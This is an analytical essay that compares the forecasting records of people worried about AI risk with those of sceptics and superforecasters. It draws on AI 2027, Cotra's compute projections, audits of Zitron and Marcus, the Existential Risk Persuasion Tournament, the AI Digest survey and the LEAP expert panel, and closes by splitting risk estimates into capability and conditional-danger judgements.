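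The scenario also showed AI progressing faster than its authors expected. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records that by publication, their rough median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2028. A central version of their model reached that point in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. The first year's progress was therefore slower than the scenario but close to the authors' forecast.

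### Cotra's errors in both directions

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train. She took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, or the total performed by every animal brain in evolutionary history. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", the computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her dates for AGI centred on the 2050s.

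Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares Cotra's projections with later data that John Crox collected. She projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her figures for spending and chip prices were quite close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow 30 percent a year but which grew 200 percent.

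This gap makes a large difference over a long projection. Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow by a factor of a trillion at the rate she expected, and about 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the actual rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, that version's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers could not directly measure and optimise their progress towards something nobody had built.

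Alexander has a stake in this verdict, since he helped write AI 2027. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say the 2050s forecast is wrong, but the error in the growth rate is well established. Her model also gave less than a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. If it arrives by then, someone who gave it 50 percent will outscore her by at least 2.3 bits on a logarithmic scoring rule.

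Yudkowsky had criticised the model for putting AGI too late. He argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would find a better method before the 2050s. Alexander thinks this was basically right, although the new method Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. This forecast is better than the ones Garfinkel collected, and much more recent.

One commenter suspected that social pressure had kept Cotra's date far enough away to seem respectable, and that she would have adjusted something else if her figure for algorithms had been higher. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that she had used the only suitable study available. The commenter answered that Cotra changed about five other things when she shortened her timelines in 2022, so the model could easily be adjusted. It is hard to settle whether social pressure affected her result, but if it did, it made a worried forecaster's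 prediction less alarming.

Cotra's short-range forecasts are easier to grade because she attaches numbers and deadlines. In December 2024 she answered a survey about AI in 2025. She reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated the leading companies' combined annualised revenue. She forecast $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the revenue error may come from the survey's starting figure for 2024, which a friend of hers thought was too low.

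In January 2026 she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. In August she scored them early, with help from two AI models. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), her newsletter, AI had already finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It had not organised a wedding or made a festival-quality short film. The hardest task to score was a publishable mathematics paper, which she had given a 20 percent chance. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could write up the results well enough.

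Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Her tally is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Her probabilities imply five successes out of ten by December, and three or four had occurred by mid-August. She points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. She also says people she respected told her in January that the forecasts were probably too bullish.

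Her January list gave a 0.5 percent chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of AI during 2026. If that doesn't happen, her logarithmic score on this question will be less than a hundredth of a bit worse than that of someone who considered it impossible.

### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

The writer Ed Zitron argues that generative AI is a bubble. Luu chose him for *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. Luu doesn't work for an AI lab but owns index funds and some investments in young companies.

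In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and claimed that big technology firms were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in 2025, to $201 billion, and was 30 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Zitron also said somebody at Google should lose their job for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of 2025, but it had 750 million. He thought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no realistic buyer and implied that it would not sell even for $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion.

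To avoid picking only the worst examples, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions and then read the posts it linked to. Luu left out untestable claims and some that could hardly fail, such as the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had counted that as a failed prediction of collapse, but OpenAI did raise the money. Luu expects the audit to contain several errors and has already corrected one, about which model Zitron meant.

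Zitron gave no probabilities, so the size of his penalty depends on how literally the grader takes his wording. Luu thinks the wording of some predictions implies more than 99.9999 percent confidence, which would make the penalty about 20 bits for each failure. If Zitron was exaggerating and meant 90 percent, the penalty is 3.3 bits for each failure, and he still did badly.

Many of these misses are about business, and a company's success or failure can be weak evidence about the technology. Alexander thinks that if investors abandoned AI, Google or another rich company would probably carry on, and progress would slow by only a year or two. Zitron's claims about the models themselves are more relevant. He missed progress that had already happened when he said in December 2024 that generative AI products had effectively been "trapped in amber for over a year", and again in January 2026 when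 he said models were basically the same as a year earlier.

### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus has a much better record than Zitron. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) describes a check of 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter against the evidence available in March 2026. More of the checkable claims were right than wrong, and Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms.

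That isn't quite the same as forecasting well. Someone can correctly say that today's models invent facts without knowing what next year's models will do. In a discussion of davegoldblatt's *Marcus AI Claims Dataset*, one commenter thought many of Marcus's weaker results were predictions that hadn't yet had time to come true.

Marcus claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were right. They included price wars, no robust solution to models making things up, and no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. But in December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from about 2 percent to about 24 percent. Whether this was a massive advance is a matter of opinion.

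Marcus had a clearer success with his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. Taylor, who grades AI predictions annually, marks it correct. But in *Review of past predictions*, Marcus concedes that events have not confirmed his suggestion that people might someday see OpenAI as the WeWork of AI, a reference to the office company whose value collapsed.

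Some critics say Marcus also underrates what models can already do. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* made this charge, but its author later doubted that the post had been a good idea and reconciled with him. In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, the games and proofs that Cotra describes make that look dated. His main claim in the same essay was that it "beggars belief" to expect solutions to all the models' weaknesses within 24 to 36 months, a period that ends in 2027 or 2028.

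Yann LeCun's record is harder to grade. His best-known claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no deadline and could still be right however well they do on tests. Some of his narrower claims have failed. In a 2022 interview he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Later chatbots could answer such questions easily. But he was right early about something much larger, the promise of neural networks. He worked on them for decades, including years when most researchers neglected them, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for the results. That success is evidence against calling him a poor judge of AI.

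### Were the people announcing AGI wrong too?

Marcus thinks the worried side has the worse record. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". He adds that the doomers sped up what they hoped to slow down, because announcing imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and encouraged governments to want the technology.

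Most of the predictions about 2025 in Taylor's list overestimated what AI would do that year. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor marks mostly false. Dario Amodei had said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which Taylor marks false in the relevant sense. One commentator gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems during the year, and none did.

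Brundage's warning came closest to failing. He wrote in 2025 that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor grades this forecast as likely false.

Taylor also points out a selection effect. Most of the striking short-term predictions come from people who expect dramatic progress soon, because people who expect an ordinary year rarely announce it. Several of the people whose predicted dates proved wrong run AI companies, and safety researchers have sometimes disagreed with them in public. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6 percent chance, although it credits the company for making a prediction at all.

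Mock's "nearly without exception" can't be right about the worried side as a whole, given the marks for Kokotajlo's story. Marcus himself says society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time. His scepticism about current models is a reason to expect danger later, but little reason to expect none.

### Matthews's case for trusting the worried community

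Matthews's conclusion is the opposite of Marcus's. In 2015 he met people who were betting their careers on a technology that barely existed, and he thought this was a poor bet. One of them, Chris Olah, went on to pioneer much of the research into how neural networks work internally and to co-found Anthropic. Another, Amanda Askell, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Matthews now thinks mainstream institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or had less reason to try.

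These careers show that the people he met were right to expect AI to matter, although Olah and Askell helped build the technology they were forecasting.

As evidence of short-range accuracy, Matthews cites the 2025 predictions of Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, which he calls "very, very accurate". Cotra, however, says she "completely bombed" the revenue question. Both can be true if Matthews is comparing her with everyone else, since her forecast of $17 billion still meant revenue would more than triple in a year. But Matthews isn't a neutral grader, because he works for the organisation where Cotra wrote her 2020 report.

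His other example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* predicted very fast progress. Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and Matthews says the total is on track for $650–700 billion. Others have found a more mixed record. *How did Leopold do* (2026) calls revenue his clearest miss, because he expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A later scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), marks three of his major predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, that freely available models would fade. The scorecard's author disclosed that AI probably wrote more than 30 percent of the text.

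Matthews qualifies his conclusion. He calls trust in a whole community a blunt heuristic and mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. He still doubts that AI-run robot factories will appear soon and thinks that economic growth of 30 percent a year is not the most likely outcome. He would once have dismissed such a forecast and would now listen to the argument for it, which is a smaller change than adopting the community's risk estimates.

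### Comparing like with like

Kokotajlo told Collier that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". Mock says almost the same about the doomers. Both can find plenty of examples because they are looking at different people.

The worried forecasters with the best marks are unusually careful. Lifland was first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, according to the biographies published when he and Kokotajlo introduced AI 2027. Cotra publishes probabilities and then reviews them. Luu, by contrast, picked Zitron because people often cite him. Comparing Cotra with Zitron partly means comparing a professional forecaster with a polemicist, and comparing Musk's dates with a cautious economist's might reverse the result.

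People who publish dated probabilities also had more chances to earn credit. Cotra can gain from an 80 percent forecast that comes true, whereas a claim LeCun makes without a date can't be scored, even if it is correct. But sceptics could have published dated probabilities and mostly didn't, so readers have no good reason to assume that their unpublished forecasts would have been excellent.

Zitron's failed forecasts count against anyone who thought AI had stopped improving by 2024, but not against Marcus, who expects AGI later and wants more safety work now, or against alignment optimists such as Belrose and Pope.

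The worried forecasters keep a limited advantage after these corrections. Several of them described AI's next few years in detail and got much of it right, and their errors don't look like simple alarmism. AI 2027 overestimated benchmark progress, while Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress in 2020 and revenue growth in 2024. Their long-term and near-term expectations are somewhat consistent, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. Readers therefore have good reason to pay attention when Kokotajlo or Cotra predicts what AI will be able to do next year.

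The advantage mostly disappears when the rival also expects rapid progress. According to Taylor's collection, Barnett, who argues against Yudkowsky and Soares's case for doom, said in 2025 that he expected AI 2027 to look roughly correct until around 2029. If it does, he and Kokotajlo will both have been right, even though they disagree about what comes afterwards.

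## Tournaments and surveys that compare accuracy with risk estimates

Everyone in a tournament answers the same questions, unlike Kokotajlo, Cotra and Zitron, who each chose what to predict. If the organisers also ask for risk estimates, they can check whether accurate forecasters are more worried about AI than inaccurate ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and most of the others in pandemics, nuclear weapons, the climate or long-run risks in general. The 172 questions ranged from AI's scores on particular benchmarks to whether humanity would survive until 2100. Participants discussed them for four months, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others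 forecast better.

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Some participants later blamed fatigue, or the difficulty of settling complicated disagreements through written comments.

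The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but both are well below the 10 percent or more that Hubinger gives for a single decade. The tournament therefore mostly compares people who think extinction unlikely with people who think it very unlikely. It provides little evidence about how far to trust Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5 percent.

The experts may not represent AI researchers in general either. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a charitable movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

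The superforecasters' low figure came partly from doubts about AI's capabilities. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. When the organisers told them to assume that it would, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, to above 1.5 percent. By their own reasoning, a superforecaster who has since concluded that AGI is coming should be more worried than in 2022, but would still be an alignment optimist. The experts would presumably have raised their 3 percent too under the same assumption.

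### How the AI questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed them in a report that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

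| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

An earlier contest had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. Scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

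The four questions in the table all depended heavily on whether language models would keep getting better at reasoning, so their results are not independent. Multiplying the four ratios as if they were gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, or 6 bits of credit, which is a large lead under the rule for weighting forecasters. If the correlation between the results is 0.5, the four questions provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

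The figures also average many people's forecasts, which makes multiplying them misleading in another way. Suppose each group contained only believers, who gave each of the four outcomes a 90 percent chance, and doubters, who gave each 1 percent. If 10 percent of superforecasters and 27 percent of experts were believers, the group averages on each question would be about 10 and 25 percent, close to the real averages of 9.7 and 24.6. Multiplying those group averages across the four questions would favour the experts by about 41 to 1.

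A reader choosing whom to trust, however, wants to know how well a typical member of each group did. The believers gave all four outcomes occurring a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, while the doubters gave it practically none. The average probability was 18 percent among the experts and 7 percent among the superforecasters, a ratio of only 2.7 to 1. The believers were right, and 2.7 times as many experts as superforecasters were believers. The real groups were surely less divided than this, so 65 to 1 is best treated as an illustration of how fast apparent credit grows when someone multiplies group figures.

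Weighting the two medians equally gives a combined risk estimate of 1.7 percent. Odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of the experts raise it to 2.3 percent, and even the full 65 to 1 raises it only to just under the experts' own 3 percent.

### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. For this comparison, the institute scored experts on questions in their own fields. Although the experts were clearly ahead on the four AI results above, experts as a whole were no better than superforecasters.

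Superforecasters would have had to gain an average of 0.18 bits on each of the other 34 questions to cancel a lead of 6 bits. A forecaster gains roughly that much over a rival by giving 90 percent to an event that happens, if the rival gives it 80 percent. The real results need not cancel so exactly, because the institute measured the overall gap in standard deviations of accuracy rather than bits. But the calculation shows how small gains on many ordinary questions can offset a large advantage on a few surprising ones.

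Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, which partly offset their worse results on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters forecast that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air that year, and experts forecast 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both cases, as they had with AI, but this time that made them less accurate.

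This suggests that some of the experts' success on AI may have come from a general tendency to expect rapid progress in the technologies they study. Two climate questions can't establish this, since the AI experts and the climate experts were different people. But readers might mistake enthusiasm for good judgement if they looked only at AI benchmarks, or caution for good judgement if they looked only at carbon capture.

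The mix of questions also favoured people who expected little to change. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change, or another of extending current trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts probably beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

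The no-change rule is no use for estimating extinction risk, because it would always give zero. A person who habitually expects little to change could do well on 38 questions, on most of which little changed, and also give a very low risk estimate. Their score would show that the habit works in ordinary years, but it wouldn't help us judge whether AI will cause a drastic change.

### Accuracy and risk estimates

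The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were close to zero, meaning there was little or no straight-line relationship between accuracy and risk estimates, and none was statistically significant. The institute also sorted participants into four groups from least to most accurate and compared their median risk estimates. It found that accuracy was not consistently associated with any position on long-term risk. It concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose views on long-term risk are most credible.

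This is the most direct evidence available on whether good forecasters are more worried about AI. It counts against a strong correlation in either direction, but the study could have missed a moderate one. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about a quarter of the time, and one of 0.1 about three-quarters of the time. If only the roughly 110 people who completed the tournament could be scored properly, the threshold would rise to about 0.19.

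Luck in the accuracy scores makes a real relationship even harder to see. Suppose a quarter of the variation in those scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then show up as only

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

and even the full 169 participants would reveal it only about half the time. The true share of luck is unknown, but 38 questions are few, and participants' results on the AI questions probably moved together.

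Even a correlation of 0.2 between accuracy and risk estimates could matter. Suppose one standard deviation in risk estimates is a factor of ten, so that someone one standard deviation above the typical estimate of 1 percent says 10 percent. The most accurate quarter of participants would then typically give risk estimates about three times as high as the least accurate quarter, or about a third as high if the correlation were negative. That difference is smaller than the eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters, but it would be a good reason to adjust one's own estimate.

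The participants were also unusually good forecasters. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the middle of a class and its bottom 3 percent. Any relationship between accuracy and beliefs about AI may be easier to see across this wider range of skill than among skilled forecasters alone.

The risk estimates are noisy too. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it asked for percentages. The wording probably had much less effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. But any such effect adds differences between people that are unrelated to their beliefs about AI, which weakens the correlation.

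Most importantly, the accuracy scores combine AI with hydrogen, carbon capture and weapons, so someone who understood AI well and climate technology badly would get a middling score. On AI alone, the group figures favour the worried side, because the AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four outcomes and a higher risk estimate. However, this compares only two groups, which differ in much besides accuracy, and it doesn't show that the most worried AI experts forecast better than other AI experts.

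Other people with strong forecasting records also disagree with the superforecasters. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group known for its success in earlier contests, polled 13 people and got a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not cause extinction, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but the different definitions alone don't easily explain such a large gap. Superforecasters' success in earlier tournaments is therefore a weak reason to prefer their risk estimate.

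The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1. But this question again tests views about capabilities, and it depends on one man's opinion. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was one in a million, so humanity's survival will provide almost no evidence in their favor unless other forecasters had put the risk much higher.

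### Predicting what other people will say

Before most of these questions had answers, the institute judged participants by how well they predicted each other's forecasts, which it had asked them to do during the 2022 tournament. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at this also forecast short-range events well, but nobody knows whether that holds for events decades away. In 2023 the institute reported that the participants who predicted others' forecasts best tended to give the lowest estimates of AI risk.

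*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers, uses this finding as one of three reasons to prefer superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. The other two are signs that people with high estimates are biased towards pessimism, and the limited evidence from earlier studies comparing superforecasters with experts. In one of those studies, superforecasters and academics were about equally good at predicting the effects of various interventions, which is hardly a reason to prefer superforecasters, though it does count against dismissing them.

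Predicting opinions also differs from predicting events, and people with extreme views start at a disadvantage. Suppose the median participant puts a risk at 3 percent, A puts it at 30 percent and B at 0.3 percent. When asked to guess the median, each gives a number halfway between it and their own estimate. A guesses 16.5 percent, which is 13.5 percentage points too high, and B guesses 1.65 percent, which is 1.35 points too low. A's error is ten times as large, although both leaned equally towards their own opinion. Measuring the errors as ratios narrows the difference, since A's guess is too high by a factor of 5.5 and B's is too low by a factor of 1.8.

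Karger and colleagues report that the people most concerned about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be, and gave unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. The researchers think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views when a wrong forecast would not soon embarrass them. If so, someone who gives a high risk for 2100 is less careful with that forecast than with questions that will resolve in two years.

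This may be true of some people, but the same pattern would appear if the worried participants were reasoning well. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's expectation of business as usual until a sudden end would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Superforecasters barely changed their estimates during the four months either, and they too had little risk of being embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100. The lack of feedback is a reason to be cautious about everyone's long-range estimates.

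The institute later compared participants' forecasts with real outcomes and did not find that more accurate participants gave lower risk estimates. This comparison is better evidence than the contest over opinions, so readers who shifted towards the superforecasters' view because of the 2023 result should probably reverse most of that shift.

### A survey of mostly worried people

Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey were closer to the pessimists. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media, and asked them how AI would progress during the year. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 73 percent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI,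 and most of those had five years or less.

Their median forecasts appear below, with results from Epoch AI, which analysed the survey with its organisers. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which arrived while the survey was open.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
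| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

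The benchmark forecasts were good and not generally too high. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was too low. Many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test for fear of inviting scrutiny. The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because opposite errors cancelled. Forecasts made before o3 appeared were about 30 percent too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 percent too high.

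Only about a third of respondents also gave usable ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Their calibration was excellent on the five benchmarks, where an average of 81 percent of the ranges contained the answer. It was worse on revenue, at 58 percent, and public concern, at 73 percent. Because the five benchmark questions were related, hundreds of people's answers to them also provide far less evidence than answers to hundreds of separate questions would.

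The survey's out-of-date starting figure, which may have misled Cotra, explains only part of the revenue error. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. The respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated how fast its revenue would grow and overestimated public alarm.

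Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. Multiplying the three medians gives 11.7 percent, slightly less than the 12.5 percent from forecasting 50 percent each time. This mostly worried group therefore did no better than chance on the questions closest to danger. Their one large error was underestimating the danger in the weapons category, where many had doubted that models could give beginners real help.

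Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the research benchmarks, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap this large would appear by chance about 39 percent of the time. That figure implies that the true difference probably lies between about 0.09 in favour of the first group and 0.24 in favour of the second. Either would be small compared with the differences between individuals.

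Splitting respondents by timeline does not separate pessimists from alignment optimists, who may expect human-level AI equally soon. Epoch AI's appendix does not split them by risk estimate, although about 100 respondents must have put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or less. Comparing their scores with everyone else's would have been a useful test. The organisers' new survey for this year, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, could allow that comparison if enough unworried people take part.

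Cotra and Wildeford, whose forecasts Matthews praised, came third and fourteenth out of 421, which helps his case a little. But most of the people they beat were also worried about AI, so their success cannot show that worried people forecast better than others.

### The expert panel in 2026

A broader group has been forecasting since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. In one early question, panelists had to predict other people's judgement, a type of question the institute had also used in the 2022 tournament. The institute revised its account of that early question after readers found an error.

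The panel has mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from the end of 2025. The median expert forecast that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a new OpenAI model scored 33 percent. AI had apparently made five years of expected progress within weeks, but a commenter pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, and earlier models together had already solved three.

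AI also nearly exceeded the panel's forecasts for longer tasks soon after the panel made them. In spring 2026, panelists forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by December, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year.

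Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the groups by how well they predicted AI progress over the past 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd, who is on the panel, also scores his own forecasts. He expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panelists gave, but it reached 94 percent by September.

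His forecast allows a rough comparison with the AI Digest survey. The survey's mostly worried respondents forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Most of the panel expected less than 32 percent, even though they answered later in 2025 and were forecasting for a date a year further off. On this benchmark, the worried respondents were far more accurate. But they were shown a starting score of 24 percent that OpenAI had measured itself, while Epoch AI measured about 19 percent for the same model, so they may have been lucky to start from a high figure.

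Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap halved. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

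The superforecasters' 0.38 percent may therefore not reflect what superforecasters think today. The panel includes different people, and this survey did not repeat the extinction question, but the doubts about capabilities that helped keep the 2022 figure low have clearly weakened. Seventy percent of the panel's superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public.

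The public is the least hopeful of the three groups and expects the slowest progress, with a median date of 2037 for eight-hour tasks. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and underestimated AI less. On the panel, the public is the most worried group and has underestimated AI about as badly as anyone. The two comparisons give no sign that more worried groups reliably forecast AI's capabilities better or worse, though a poor opinion of AI's effects is not the same as a high probability of extinction.

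## Whether accuracy about capabilities carries over to risk

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with risk estimates. This is less surprising given that a risk estimate combines a judgement about how powerful AI will become with a judgement about what will happen if it does, and nearly all the resolved questions are about the first.

### Two judgements in one number

We can write a risk estimate as a product:

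chance of catastrophe = chance of very powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

The formula leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause, but it shows why the same news affects people differently. Suppose a capability sceptic sees a 20 percent chance that very powerful AI arrives this century, and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The sceptic's risk estimate is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent. If years of fast progress persuade the sceptic to raise the first figure to 90 percent, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent, although the sceptic has learned nothing new about how dangerous such an AI would be.

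An alignment optimist who gives powerful AI a 95 percent chance of arriving, and a 2 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, has a risk estimate of 1.9 percent. Certainty that it will arrive would raise that estimate only to 2 percent. A pessimist who gives 95 and 90 percent would go from 86 percent to 90. Fast progress is therefore strong evidence against the capability sceptic's estimate, but it leaves the alignment optimist and the pessimist about as far apart as before.

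Some capability sceptics would change their risk estimates much less. A sceptic who gives catastrophe only a 2 percent chance if powerful AI arrives would raise their overall estimate from 0.4 percent to 1.8 percent. The tournament's superforecasters seem closer to this case, since assuming transformative AI only roughly quadrupled their very low estimate and left it far below any pessimist's.

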